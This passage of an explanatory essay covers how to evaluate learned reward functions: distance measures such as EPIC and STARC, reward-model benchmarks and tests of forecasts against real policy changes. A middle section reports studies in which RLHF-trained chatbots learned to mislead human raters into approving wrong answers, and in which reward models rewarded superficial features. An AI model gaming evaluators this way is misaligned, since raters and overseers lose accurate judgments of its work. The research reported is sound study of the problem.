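For the bus manager, let π be the policy of replacing the engine every month. It costs 3.65 a month forever, so its value from either state is −3.65/(1−0.9) = −36.5. Keeping a new engine for one month and then following π is worth 0 + 0.9 × (−36.5) = −32.85, which is 3.65 better. Keeping an old one is worth −2.20 − 32.85 = −35.05, which is 1.45 better. The standard version of the reward is therefore 3.65 for keeping a new engine, 1.45 for keeping an old one, and 0 for replacing either. The researcher got the same reward earlier by assuming that replacing costs nothing, because choosing π serves the same purpose as choosing an anchor action. All four rewards that fitted the manager's behavior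 have this standard version.

Now take a learned reward that has the right replacement cost but treats old engines as free to run. Its standard version is 3.65 and 3.65. Dividing each pair of numbers by its length gives (0.93, 0.37) for the true reward and (0.71, 0.71) for the learned one. Half the straight-line distance between these points is

½·√(0.22² + 0.34²) = 0.20

Halving keeps the distance between 0 and 1. The next table compares several learned rewards with the true one. The EPIC column gives equal weight to every combination of engine, action and next engine, including impossible ones. Regret is normalised and calculated starting with a new engine.

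| Learned reward | Plain distance | EPIC | STARC | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replacing costs nothing | 7.29 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| True reward times 100 | 555 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Log of the choice probabilities | 3.58 | 0.36 | 0 | 0 |
| Old engines cost 3.00 to run | 0.80 | 0.11 | 0.10 | 0 |
| Old engines cost 1.90 to run | 0.30 | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.13 |
| Old engines cost nothing to run | 2.20 | 0.26 | 0.20 | 0.13 |
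| True reward times −1 | 11.2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Plain distance puts the harmless rewards in the first three rows further from the true reward than the harmful one that treats old engines as free. EPIC has the same problem when the reward is the log of the choice probabilities. DARD gives that reward a distance of 0 if we count only transitions that can happen.

The rows with running costs of 3.00 and 1.90 show that a smaller STARC distance doesn't always mean less regret. The true cost is 2.20, and never replacing an engine is the best policy only when the cost is below about 1.92. The estimate of 1.90 is much closer to the true cost than 3.00 is, but it falls below that threshold and so wrongly favors never replacing an engine. STARC depends on how a reward ranks every pair of policies, whereas the regret column depends only on which policy ranks first.

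### Soundness and completeness

Skalse and colleagues define two properties that a distance d should have. It is sound if a small distance guarantees low regret. More exactly, some constant U must exist such that, whenever the learned reward ranks policy π₂ at least as high as π₁,

(J(π₁) − J(π₂)) / (max J − min J) ≤ U·d

The left side is the share of the achievable range that someone loses by switching from π₁ to π₂ based on the learned reward. U can depend on the environment but not on the two rewards.

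A distance is complete if a large value always means that something can go wrong. Formally, there must be a constant L > 0 such that any two rewards at distance d allow at least one such switch that loses a share of at least L·d. If the distance is also sound, it is large for every dangerous reward.

Every STARC distance has both properties. The proof of soundness applies the earlier limit on every error to the standardised rewards, then undoes the scaling. In the bus example, this gives a limit on normalised regret of about 8.2 times the distance. For the estimate of 1.90, with a distance of 0.034, the limit is 0.28, about twice the actual regret. For the reward that treats old engines as free, the limit is above 1, so it rules out no possible value.

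EPIC has a regret bound, but it is not sound in this sense because the bound scales with the overall size of the reward, not with the range of returns a policy can achieve. Suppose two rewards have the same huge, varied values on impossible transitions and tiny, opposite values on possible ones. Their correlation is almost perfect, so the EPIC distance is close to 0, even though a policy that is best under one reward is worst under the other.

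EPIC and DARD are not complete either. Skalse and colleagues show this for DARD with three states in a loop, where every action leads to the next state. If two rewards are zero on every possible transition, all policies have the same return under both, but the DARD distance between them can still be nonzero because they differ on impossible transitions.

Some of this is a disagreement about what to measure. Gleave and colleagues deliberately include impossible transitions because they may become possible in deployment. They also note that no distance can guarantee a minimum regret in every environment. For example, if the next state is random whatever the agent does, every policy can do equally well even if the rewards are completely different.

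STARC's guarantee holds only for the dynamics used to calculate the distance. If replacement engines start arriving worn out, the STARC distance for the log of the choice probabilities rises from 0 to 0.19, so EPIC's distance of 0.36 was a justified warning about this kind of change. A team that can simulate the deployment setting should calculate the STARC distance with that setting's dynamics. If the team doesn't know the deployment dynamics, a STARC distance of 0 under the training dynamics is weak evidence that the reward will work elsewhere.

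Skalse and colleagues also prove that any two distances with both properties agree up to constant factors, and conclude that no substantial improvement on STARC is possible. But these factors can matter in practice. Skalse and Abate use a version whose first step picks the equivalent reward with the smallest numbers overall. For the reward that treats old engines as free, this version gives a distance of 0.37 instead of 0.20. A cutoff such as "accept anything below 0.3" is therefore meaningful only if the team says which version it used.

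### How well the distances predict regret

Skalse and colleagues compared 223 measures on 49,152 pairs of random rewards, in random environments with 32 states and 4 actions. They calculated each measure's correlation with regret, this time counting only the policies that were best under each reward.

| Measure | Correlation with regret |
|---|---|
| EPIC | 0.778 |
| DARD | 0.782 |
| STARC, using VAL and straight-line distance | 0.856 |
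| STARC, using VAL and the sum of absolute differences | 0.873 |

With the other steps held fixed, VAL did better than EPIC's first step in 40 of 42 comparisons. The advantage is moderate, since squaring the correlations suggests that EPIC accounts for about 61% of the variation in regret and the best version in the table for about 76%. The choice of size and distance measures could matter more than the choice of first step. When the researchers changed EPIC's second step to use largest values instead of squares, its correlation with regret fell from 0.778 to 0.052.

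These environments were small enough to calculate V and the distances exactly. In larger ones, a team has to estimate V with a neural network and the distances from samples. Skalse and colleagues tried this on Reacher, a simulated robot arm with continuous movements. They did not halve the distance, so it ranges from 0 to 2.

| Reward compared with the true one | Estimated distance |
|---|---|
| True reward with potential shaping | 0.897 |
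| Reward with a second, less valuable target | 1.257 |
| Random reward | 1.378 |
| Negative of the true reward | 1.706 |

The first distance should be 0 and the last should be 2. Skalse and colleagues think the estimates are too large because noise can only add to a sum of absolute values. The estimates still rank the rewards correctly, which is enough for choosing between learned rewards. To judge whether a reward is good enough, a team could include a shaped copy of the true reward as a control. On Reacher, an estimate of about 0.9 would then be the best any reward could be expected to get.

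### Sparse data and imperfect training

The survey *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) recommends distances like these when a dataset includes true rewards, because they don't require training a policy. But a dataset usually covers only a small part of what could happen. For example, an agent that moves one square at a time on a ten-by-ten grid can make fewer than 400 different transitions, while there are at least 10,000 pairs of squares.

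Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos (2025), in *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity*, tested how missing transitions affect EPIC. They applied random potential shaping to a constant reward in an eight-state problem, so EPIC's first step should always give 0. It did when the data included every transition. The results had a standard deviation of 2.8 with 33% of transitions missing and 7.4 with 77% missing.

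The Sparsity Resilient Reward Distance (SRRD) adds further averages to the first step so that it relies mostly on transitions that tend to appear in the data. The tests used rewards to identify which of several agents had produced a set of behavior, in settings that included computer games, robot demonstrations and hospital records. SRRD was significantly more accurate than EPIC in 22 of 28 tests and than DARD in 24. This is evidence that SRRD separates different rewards well, but not that it predicts regret.

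Nyanhongo and colleagues did not include STARC in these tests. They object that it needs value functions, which can take nearly as much computation to estimate as training a policy, and these distances were meant to avoid that computation. The objection is strongest for large problems. But STARC needs the values of only one fixed policy, which can simply act at random, and the researcher can choose a policy that makes the calculation easy.

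*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) suggests more caution about all such distances. It studies methods that revise a reward function over several rounds and keep the best version from each. The policies improved, but the rewards did not get closer to the benchmark's reference reward. The rank correlation between EPIC distance and benchmark score was −0.08 on a set of robot-arm tasks and +0.08 on a set of MuJoCo physics simulations, although it ranged from −0.4 to +0.4 on individual tasks.

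This doesn't contradict the theorems, because EPIC's bound applies to policies optimal for each reward, and these policies came from imperfect training. As with the reward models that Razin and colleagues studied, a reward can train a policy well without being accurate. The bound is also not very informative for rewards far from the reference. The measurements used transitions from a competent policy, which is the kind of coverage that hid the flaw in Mirage.

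## Judge a reward model when the true reward is unknown

Measuring a reward distance requires a reference reward, and for chatbots there usually isn't one. Without one, a team can't measure the error in a chatbot's reward model or directly measure the chatbot's regret.

Comparing two chatbots is a little easier. Regret is J(π*) − J(π), and J(π*) is the same for both, so the difference in their regrets is the difference in their average true rewards. A team needs the value of the best policy only to know how much room for improvement is left. But it still has to estimate J for each chatbot, which requires a stand-in for the true reward.

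### Three stand-ins

The easiest substitute for the true reward is a second, stronger reward model. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) compares 13 reward models by treating another, ArmoRM, as the true reward. This makes it possible to score any number of answers, but it hides any flaw that ArmoRM shares with the models under test. For example, if they all overrate long answers, the comparison won't reveal the error. Shang and colleagues found similar trends when they used a different reward model as the true reward and when they used a GPT model as the judge. The trends are therefore unlikely to come from a quirk of ArmoRM, although all three judges could share a bias.

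Human ratings are closer to what most teams care about. They are also slow and expensive, and raters miss mistakes.

The third option is to use tasks with checkable answers, such as maths problems and programs that must pass a set of tests. These are objective but narrow. A maths checker usually tests only the final answer, so bad reasoning that reaches the right answer still gets full marks. Program tests cover only some of the inputs a program might receive.

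A stand-in for the true reward can be inaccurate and still compare two chatbots correctly. If raters' approval rates are 10 percentage points too high for both, the difference between the rates is still right. The comparison can go wrong when training changes the answers in ways that also change the stand-in's error.

### When approval rises and correctness doesn't

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested this on tasks where they knew the right answers. (This is a different Wen from the first author of *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*.) In the reading task, a chatbot chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the programming task, it wrote a program, which counted as correct if it passed every test the dataset had for that task, about 34 on average.

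People judged each chatbot's answers before and after PPO training. The 35 raters on the reading task had three minutes per question, and the ten student programmers had ten minutes per program and could run their own tests. None of them knew which version of the chatbot had produced an answer.

| | Reading, reward model built for the task | Reading, general reward model | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
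| Change in approval, in points | +6.0 | +9.4 | +14.3 |
| Wrong judgments, before and after | 42.9%, 58.5% | 40.8%, 48.2% | 31.3%, 45.7% |
| Wrong answers approved, before and after | 41.0%, 65.1% | 46.7%, 70.2% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three. With the general reward model, it fell by 1.8 points while approval rose by 9.4. The approval rate equals the share of correct answers, plus the share wrongly approved, minus the share wrongly rejected. Wrong approvals minus wrong rejections therefore rose by 11.2 points. Their sum, the overall error rate, rose by 7.4. Together, these changes mean that wrong approvals rose by 9.3 points and wrong rejections fell by 1.9, so raters' mistakes account for the whole apparent improvement.

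In the programming task, the training reward was 1 if a program passed the two easiest tests and 0 otherwise. This crude rule had a correlation of 0.59 with the raters' judgments, nearly as high as the 0.63 between raters. True correctness had a correlation of only 0.49 with their judgments. The rule therefore predicted the raters' judgments well but was a poor model of the correctness they were trying to judge.

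Approval can also fail to reflect a real improvement. When Wen and colleagues trained chatbots on correctness itself, the chatbots were right more often, but approval rose only slightly or fell. In the reading task, training did nothing to improve the arguments, and more raters chose "unsure".

### A failed replication

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the training code in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'* and found two problems with the reading task. The reward models saw the question, the two options and the argument, but not the passage, so they could not check which answer was right. The chatbot saw the passage, but the code cut it so short that GPT-4o judged 86–88% of the questions unanswerable. In the replication, the trained chatbot gave the same answer letter about 98% of the time.

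Chandna and colleagues then repeated the training with the general reward model. They showed both models the full passage, switched to a newer chatbot, and let it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original training it had stayed near 50%. When they kept the newer chatbot but cut the passages again, accuracy stayed close to chance, though it no longer fell as the training reward rose. They did not repeat the human ratings, and they only briefly examined the programming task, where the code had cut short about a third of the problems.

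*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* presents its set-up as standard practice. The researchers replied in *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, another version of the critique, that common training software often cuts text short. They had withheld the passage on purpose, to imitate people who don't have time to check a long source.

That is a reasonable way to study weak supervision, but neither the chatbot nor the reward model could usually tell what was true during training. The reading results are therefore poor evidence about how often ordinary training misleads people, though both sides accept that the incentive exists. The result about human ratings is less affected, because it doesn't depend on how the chatbots came to behave as they did. Raters judged one answer at a time and approved more answers after the chatbots were trained, although the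 answers were right only about as often as before.

### What ranking accuracy predicts

Most teams first encounter a reward model through its benchmark score. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark of 1,865 prompts, most of them unpublished questions from real chatbot users. For most prompts, the reward model must score the one right answer above three wrong ones, so guessing earns 25%. One part also checks the sizes of the gaps between scores. If the prompt asks for a color of the rainbow, "red" and "green" should score about the same, and both should score well above any wrong answer.

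These scores predict best-of-N results well. Malik and colleagues used each of 113 reward models to choose among 16 answers from the same chatbot, on seven sets of tasks covering maths, programming, factual questions and instructions. The correlation between benchmark score and average task performance was 0.87.

A chatbot was then trained with PPO using 17 reward models. Before this training, the chatbot averaged 54.1 over nine sets of tasks, and a version trained with DPO on the same kind of preference data scored 60.3. Reward models with very low benchmark scores led to worse results. But reward models with benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5 all led to roughly the DPO result, so a gain of nearly 19 points made little difference to the chatbot.

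That result came from a reward model and chatbot that were well matched. Performance dropped sharply when the reward model came from a different line of models, even if its benchmark score was among the highest. This happened even though Tulu 3, the chatbot in these experiments, and Llama 3.1 Instruct, the source of the mismatched reward models, both descend from the same Llama base model. Results also got worse when the reward model had learned from different kinds of prompts than those used in PPO. Malik and colleagues therefore recommend applying the recipe of a high-scoring reward model to one's own chatbot instead of downloading the finished model.

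The PPO figures use the best checkpoint from each set of runs, so a chatbot that improves and then collapses is scored at its peak. This probably makes the reward models look more alike than they are. A team can choose checkpoints this way only if it has some other way to tell when to stop training.

In *R-Align*, Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026) followed chatbots during training and found a collapse. They studied generative reward models, which write out their reasons before choosing between two answers. They used two that had almost the same accuracy on three benchmarks, each to train the same chatbot, Qwen3-8B.

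| | Qwen3-14B | RRM-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Right choices: HelpSteer3 | 74.1% | 74.7% |
| Right choices: RewardBench 2, in pairs | 87.9% | 88.5% |
| Right choices: PPE-Preference | 65.2% | 65.1% |
| Right choices with wrong reasons: HelpSteer3 | 40.0% | 59.0% |
| Right choices with wrong reasons: RewardBench 2 | 20.1% | 36.7% |
| Right choices with wrong reasons: PPE-Preference | 36.9% | 62.4% |
| Chatbot after training | Improved | Collapsed |

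The training reward rose steadily in both cases, so it did not reveal the collapse. Lai and colleagues think the collapse happened because the reward model made its choices for the wrong reasons. In their example, someone is upset about a failed presentation, and the reward model correctly prefers the kinder of two replies, but does so because that reply has bullet points. A chatbot trained on such judgments can learn to use bullet points instead of being kind.

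A proposed fidelity score counts a reward model's choice only if both the choice and the reasons for it are right. Its correlation with the chatbot's performance after training was 0.92 to 0.96, depending on the benchmark, compared with 0.22 to 0.38 for ordinary accuracy. But much of that gap comes from one reward model, RRM-32B. Without it, the published figures for the other six give correlations of 0.81 to 0.92 for fidelity and 0.65 to 0.81 for accuracy. Fidelity still correlates better, but six reward models are too few to say by how much. In one case, further training lowered a reward model's fidelity on HelpSteer3 from 44.5% to 40.1%, but the chatbot trained with it did very slightly better than before.

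There are two more reasons for caution. Qwen3-14B comes from the same family as the chatbot, which could explain part of its success. Gemini 3 Pro wrote most of the reference reasons and judged whether other models' reasons matched them, so its judgment serves as the ground truth in this test. As one would expect from this setup, it had the lowest rate of wrong reasons.

### One reward model, several verdicts

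*Nemotron-Cascade* (Wang, Lee and colleagues, 2025), NVIDIA's account of training its own models, reports similar findings. NVIDIA trained reward models with 7 to 72 billion parameters, which scored between 92.0 and 95.2 on the original RewardBench. Low-scoring reward models usually led to poor chatbots, but the highest-scoring one didn't always lead to the best chatbot. With the smallest reward model, the chatbot raised its reward mainly by writing longer answers, while answer length stayed much more stable with the largest.

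Even for the largest reward model, the verdict depended on which benchmark stood in for the true reward. After an 8-billion-parameter chatbot was trained with it, the chatbot's score rose from 70.0 to 90.1 on ArenaHard, where another language model judges the answers, and from 56.7 to 67.2 on a set of programming problems. But its score fell from 70.8 to 50.1 on IFEval, which checks whether answers obey exact instructions such as a word limit. Wang and colleagues suggest that the reward model gave higher scores to answers with qualities people like, even when those qualities conflicted with the instructions.

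They next trained the chatbot to follow instructions, using an automatic checker as the reward. Early attempts undid some of the previous gains, because the checker gives a badly written summary full marks as long as it has fewer than 300 words. After they modified the procedure and trained further, the final model scored 87.9 on ArenaHard and 90.2 on IFEval. A team that tracked only one of these scores would have missed a drop of 20 points in the other.

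They didn't rely on the reward model for maths, because including maths prompts at this stage had lowered performance on a maths competition by 2%. They removed those prompts and later used a checker instead. Their experience also complicates the advice about lineage, because the training worked even though the 72-billion-parameter reward model came from Qwen2.5 and the chatbots came from Qwen3, a later generation of the same family.

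### Why small gaps between scores slow training

A chatbot's probability of giving an answer is proportional to e raised to a number called the answer's logit. In the simplest case, where training can adjust each logit separately, policy-gradient training changes the logit of answer y at the rate

π(y)·(r(y) − V)

Here π(y) is the answer's current probability, r(y) is its learned reward, and V is the average learned reward of the chatbot's answers. An answer gets a strong push only if it is fairly common and its learned reward is far from V.

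If the common answers all have scores close to V, every push is weak. Razin and colleagues measure this with the reward variance, the average squared distance between an answer's score and V. They prove that the time needed to raise the true reward by a given amount is at least proportional to the variance raised to the power −1/3.

Suppose a reward model correctly gives 0 to poor answers, 0.9 to good ones and 1 to excellent ones. A weak chatbot gives poor and good answers equally often, so the variance of its rewards is 0.2025. A strong chatbot gives good and excellent answers equally often, so the variance of its rewards is 0.0025, which is 81 times smaller. Other things being equal, the minimum training time in the theorem is about 4.3 times as long for the strong chatbot, even though the reward model ranks every answer correctly for both.

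Variance depends on scale too. Multiplying every score by 10 multiplies the variance by 100, so a team should put reward models on a common scale before comparing them. Some training methods, such as GRPO, rescale the scores for each prompt, but Razin and colleagues report that their conclusions still hold for chatbots trained with GRPO.

### How the true reward can stall training

High variance isn't enough either. Shang and colleagues show that training on the true reward can get stuck near a mediocre answer, and that a suitable error in the reward can prevent this.

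In their example, the best answer has a reward of 1, a mediocre answer 0.8, and all others −1. Suppose a chatbot starts by giving the mediocre answer 20% of the time, and the best answer and 79 bad ones 1% of the time each. The average reward is 0.01 + 0.16 − 0.79 = −0.62. The pushes are therefore

mediocre answer: 0.20 × (0.8 + 0.62) = 0.284

best answer: 0.01 × (1 + 0.62) = 0.016

The best answer's reward is further above average than the mediocre answer's, but the best answer is so rare that its logit rises about 18 times more slowly. As the mediocre answer becomes more likely, all the others become less likely, including the best one. By the time the chatbot gives the mediocre answer 99% of the time, the best answer's probability has fallen to about 0.014%. The average reward is then 0.78, so the gradient on the best answer's logit is 0.00014 × 0.22, about 500 times smaller than at the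 start. The chatbot would eventually learn to give the best answer, but not in any practical amount of time.

Now suppose the reward model wrongly gives the mediocre answer −1. Only the best answer then scores above average, so it gains probability from the start, though slowly at first. The table shows the chatbot's average true reward over time, in units where each logit's rate of change equals its push.

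| Training time | Trained on the true reward | Trained with the error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.62 | −0.62 |
| 11 | 0.62 | −0.63 |
| 50 | 0.78 | −0.28 |
| 64 | 0.78 | 0.91 |

The error helps only in a long run, and a team that stopped at 50 would think it disastrous. It also does serious harm in best-of-N. With 16 draws from the original chatbot, selecting by the true reward gives an average of 0.79. Selecting by the reward model with the error gives −0.39, because the sample usually doesn't include the best answer and the reward model doesn't distinguish the mediocre answer from the bad ones.

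Shang and colleagues prove that the delay can be arbitrarily long if the best answer is rare enough at the start. They assume in the proof that the answers are unrelated. If the best answer resembles the mediocre one, training that favors one also favors the other, and the chatbot may not get stuck. If training that favors the mediocre answer makes the best one less likely, the chatbot may never reach the best answer.

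### Harmful, benign and beneficial errors

Whether an error matters therefore depends on the chatbot as well as the reward model. Giving a bad answer the highest score is obviously harmful. Giving it a middling score can also do harm if the chatbot produces that answer often, because training can get stuck on it, as it did on the mediocre answer.

An error is usually benign if the answer still scores below the chatbot's average, since training makes that answer less likely anyway. The exception is an error that pushes the best answer below the average. Errors on answers the chatbot almost never gives are also benign, at least for a while. In the theorem behind this claim, the maximum probability such answers can have shrinks exponentially as training gets longer. Learned reward A, from the example with a thousand answers, had its one error on a rare answer, but that answer had the highest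 score, so a long enough training run would find it, though a short one might not.

Beneficial errors lower the score of a common, mediocre answer, as in the example. Introducing them deliberately requires knowing which answers are mediocre, but a team that designs a reward by hand often knows this.

Shang and colleagues tested this by asking a small chatbot to satisfy two constraints at once, such as starting the response with a verb. One reward gave half a point for each constraint. The other gave a full point for satisfying both and nothing otherwise. When one constraint was much easier for the chatbot at the start, it could learn only that one with half points but both with the all-or-nothing reward. When the two were about equally easy, both rewards tended to work. In some exceptions, half points worked and the all-or-nothing reward failed. The chatbot can learn nothing from an all-or-nothing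 reward until it happens to satisfy both constraints.

*The Policy Cliff* (Xu, 2025) shows that when two answers have almost the same learned reward, a tiny change in the reward can switch the best policy from one to the other. The switch can make the chatbot's answers much worse if the two are tied only because the reward leaves something out, for example when it gives the same score to an honest solution and to a right answer with an invented justification. A bonus for varied answers makes the policy change smoothly, but the chatbot then sometimes gives worse answers. Xu interprets the rise in misleading answers as such a switch, which fits the theory but doesn't test it.

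### Counting only the errors that matter

Shang and colleagues turned their classification into a new version of ranking accuracy, called harm-aware accuracy. Suppose the chatbot's own answers score 2 on average, and the reward model gives 0.5 to the answer people preferred and 1 to the one they rejected. Ordinary accuracy counts this as a mistake, but harm-aware accuracy doesn't, because both scores are below 2 and training would make both answers less likely.

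They trained four language models with each of 13 reward models, ran each combination three times, and used ArmoRM to measure the improvement. Harm-aware accuracy usually predicted the improvement better than ordinary accuracy did. Picking the reward model with the highest harm-aware accuracy also usually came closer to the best available improvement than picking by ordinary accuracy. But the correlation with improvement stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative. Giving less weight to rare answers didn't help consistently.

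Harm-aware accuracy also has a loophole. It counts no mistakes for a reward model that scores every answer in the benchmark below the chatbot's average, even if the model ranks them all backwards. So it is better as a supplement to ordinary accuracy than as a replacement. Neither measure predicts training results nearly as well as RewardBench 2 predicts best-of-N results.

### An order of tests

It makes sense to start with the cheapest tests, as long as each one is used only for what it can show.

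1. Use benchmark accuracy to reject reward models, not to choose among the good ones. A very low score is a reliable bad sign, but the difference between two high scores predicts little about training. If the reward model explains its choices, read some of the explanations.

2. Draw answers from the chatbot that the reward model will actually train, on the prompts training will use. Check how widely the scores vary for each prompt, and read the highest-scoring answers. If the system will only select among samples, measure its results on checkable tasks with the number of draws it will use in practice. The team can then skip the next step.

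3. Train the chatbot briefly with two or three of the remaining reward models, preferably including one built from the chatbot itself. Save checkpoints and test them on several kinds of checkable task, including some that may conflict with what raters like, such as strict word limits. Track answer length as well. A rising training reward shows only that the optimiser is working. A short run can also miss both a late collapse and a slow start, so the team should repeat these tests during the full run, and keep one set of tasks that it never uses to choose a checkpoint.

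4. Ask people to compare the chatbot before and after training, without telling them which is which. Include questions with known answers, and report how often raters approve wrong answers from each version. If that rate rises, a rise in approval is not good evidence of improvement. With 250 answers from each version and approval near 50%, the standard error of the difference is about 4.5 points, so a gain of 5 points could easily be chance.

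For questions whose answers nobody can check, the team has to assume that raters make about the same mistakes as on questions with known answers. The team can test this assumption by giving some raters much more time or access to the sources. If their verdicts differ from those of the hurried raters, the team should trust the verdicts given with more time or sources and collect more of them.

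## Test forecasts against changes that really happened

A team can check a forecast of behavior directly, whereas reward models, hurried raters and checkable tasks all stand in for a true reward that nobody can observe. The team predicts what people will do under new conditions, waits for the change, and counts how many did it. Economists have tested structural models this way, but not often, and the rarity of such tests was one of the complaints in the 2010 debate. Several of the models they tested use the softmax rule that is also common in reward learning.

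### Forecasting a railway's passengers

Daniel McFadden's team surveyed commuters in 1972, while BART, the rail system around San Francisco Bay, was still under construction. The team ran a larger survey in 1973, fitted a softmax model to how people traveled to work, and interviewed the same people again in 1975, when the trains were running. Access Magazine (2002) gives the results.

| Way of getting to work | Forecast | Actual |
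|---|---|---|
| BART | 6.3% | 6.2% |
| Bus | 14.9% | 12.2% |
| Carpool | 22.9% | 21.7% |
| Driving alone | 55.8% | 59.9% |

The official forecast gave BART about 15% of work trips, so the model was far more accurate on the number that mattered most. It did less well on the other rows, and overall it put about 4% of commuters in the wrong row, mostly because more people drove alone than it predicted. If the BART row had been off by that much, the forecast would not have counted as a success. Pathak and Shi (2017), in *How Well Do Structural Demand Models Work*, quote McFadden's later remark that the team was "lucky to be so accurate", given the standard errors of its forecasts.

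### Boston's school reform

In the revised version of their paper, Pathak and Shi (2018) say they know of no other study since BART that published a choice model's forecasts before a reform and then compared them with the outcome. They studied public schools in Boston, where families rank the schools they want and an algorithm assigns places using the rankings, some priorities and a lottery. A family can't gain by misreporting its preferences under this algorithm, so the rankings are unusually good data on what families want.

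Until 2013, families chose mainly among the 25 to 30 elementary schools in their part of the city. In 2014 the city gave each family a list based on its address, which included every school within a mile and the nearest few schools in the city's higher quality tiers. For a typical applicant to K1, the year before compulsory schooling, the reform removed sixteen options, added three and kept nine. The change was about as large for K2, the first compulsory year.

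City officials had used an earlier report by Pathak and Shi to compare possible plans. After the city chose one, and before families submitted their rankings, the two economists posted forecasts of its effects. Their softmax model gives each school a value and adds weights for features such as walking distance and having a sibling at the school. They compared it with a simple rule that has nothing to estimate. Under the rule, families rank a child's current school first, then a sibling's school, then suitable language programs for children learning English, then schools in a better tier, and break ties by distance.

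(They also tried a model whose weights vary between families, which did about as well as the ordinary softmax model. They published its specification in advance, but it took too long to fit for the forecasts to be ready before the reform.)

The forecasts covered three outcomes in each of 14 neighborhoods: a child's chance of getting a place at a top-tier school if the family ranked such schools first, the distance to the assigned school, and the number of children without a place after the first round. The table combines the errors across neighborhoods, so its figures are useful for comparing methods but aren't typical errors for a single neighborhood.

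| Outcome | Softmax, as published | Simple rule, as published | Softmax, actual applicants | Simple rule, actual applicants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| K1: chance of a top-tier place (points) | 13 | 26 | 5 | 22 |
| K1: distance (miles) | 0.19 | 0.34 | 0.15 | 0.21 |
| K1: children without a place | 22 | 30 | 7 | 8 |
| K2: chance of a top-tier place (points) | 15 | 13 | 12 | 22 |
| K2: distance (miles) | 0.13 | 0.14 | 0.08 | 0.15 |
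| K2: children without a place | 41 | 34 | 14 | 15 |

In the published forecasts, the softmax model beat the rule on every outcome for K1, but the rule did slightly better on two of the three outcomes for K2. The model was also overconfident, as its 95% intervals for K2 contained the actual number of children without a place in only two of the 14 neighborhoods.

An ordinary test on held-out data had not revealed this. Before the reform, Pathak and Shi used 2012 data to forecast outcomes for 2013, when families' options hadn't changed. In that test, the softmax model's error for top-tier places in K2 was 5 points, compared with 31 for the rule.

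Most of the error came from forecasts of who would apply, so it doesn't show whether the model had families' preferences right. Pathak and Shi expected 1,482 children to continue into K2 from the grade below, but 2,051 did, because the forecasters had misunderstood how the city recorded such children. They expected 2,196 new K2 applicants and got 1,875. They also expected 30.8% of K2 applicants to qualify for English-learner programs, but another office had changed the language test and only 14.6% did.

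Pathak and Shi reran the forecasts with the actual applicants, and the last two columns of the table show the results. The softmax model then did better than the rule on all six outcomes, though only barely on the number of children without a place. The rule's error for top-tier places in K2 rose from 13 points to 22, because its mistakes about choices had been offsetting the mistakes about applicants.

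### Steady forecasts from unsteady parameters

Pathak and Shi also refitted the softmax model to the rankings families submitted after the reform. With the actual applicants, the refitted model's forecasts were no better overall than the original's. The error for top-tier places rose from 5 to 7 points in K1 and from 12 to 13 in K2, and the error for children without a place didn't change in either grade. They conclude that the original model had captured a stable part of families' preferences.

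Some of its parameters were not stable at all.

| Weight in the softmax model | 2012 | 2013 | 2014 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walking distance | −0.37 | −0.40 | −0.56 |
| English-learner program, for children who qualify | 1.55 | 1.21 | 0.54 |
| School's test scores × neighborhood income | 0.42 | −0.91 | 1.76 |

A change in the amount of noise in families' choices could make every weight larger or every weight smaller, but it couldn't make one grow while another shrank, or reverse a sign. The last row changed sign between 2012 and 2013, before the reform, so the new lists can't explain that either. A likely reason is that income, race and test scores are correlated in Boston, so several combinations of weights imply much the same choices. Someone who wanted to know whether richer families care more about test scores would get a different answer each year, even though the forecasts of school places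 would barely change.

Accuracy for individual families was also a poor guide. The softmax model guessed the wrong first choice for 54% of K1 applicants, compared with 59% for the rule. But to match each school's actual share of first choices in each neighborhood, only 20% of the softmax model's predicted choices would have had to move to another school, compared with 41% of the rule's. The rule predicts the same school for all similar families on a street, while the softmax model spreads its predictions across schools, so many of its errors about individuals cancel.

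### Would the city have chosen a different plan?

Forecast errors matter to a city if they lead it to choose a worse plan. Pathak and Shi therefore examined how the errors changed the ranking of eight plans, including the old one. Nobody can observe how the rejected plans would have performed, so the reference is the softmax model refitted to the 2014 rankings, with the actual applicants.

They took pairs of plans that differed by more than a trivial amount and counted how often a forecast ranked them in the opposite order from the reference. Across all outcomes and neighborhoods, the softmax model fitted before the reform reversed 5% of the pairs when given the actual applicants and 16% when given the previous year's. The simple rule reversed 32%, and guessing would reverse half.

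These percentages measure a kind of ranking accuracy, so they needn't match regret. The forecasts for the Allston-Brighton neighborhood show the difference. The table gives a K1 applicant's chance of a top-tier place. Both forecasts use the previous year's applicants.

| Plan | Reference | Softmax forecast | Simple rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old plan, 3 zones | 72.0% | 84.3% | 100% |
| Address-based plan, as adopted | 77.5% | 96.3% | 55.0% |
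| Address-based plan, longer lists | 79.1% | 97.8% | 57.0% |
| 6 zones | 87.3% | 94.5% | 54.3% |
| 9 zones | 86.5% | 94.2% | 54.4% |
| 10 zones | 98.4% | 100.0% | 64.9% |
| 11 zones | 86.4% | 94.2% | 54.2% |
| 23 zones | 86.7% | 94.6% | 57.6% |

Suppose the city had cared only about this column of figures. The softmax forecast puts 8 of 22 pairs in the wrong order, but it still picks the ten-zone plan, which is the best in the reference, so its regret is zero. The rule picks the old plan, which is the worst, for a regret of 26.4 points and a normalized regret of 1. If the ten-zone plan had been unavailable, the softmax forecast would have picked the address-based plan with longer lists, for a regret of 8.2 points.

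The real decision involved many neighborhoods, travel distances and school capacity, and Pathak and Shi think a better forecast of applicants might have led Boston to choose another plan. Another limitation is that the reference is itself a softmax model, so comparing forecasts with it can't reveal any error that the two softmax models share, and probably makes the softmax forecast look too good relative to the rule.

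### Holding out half an experiment

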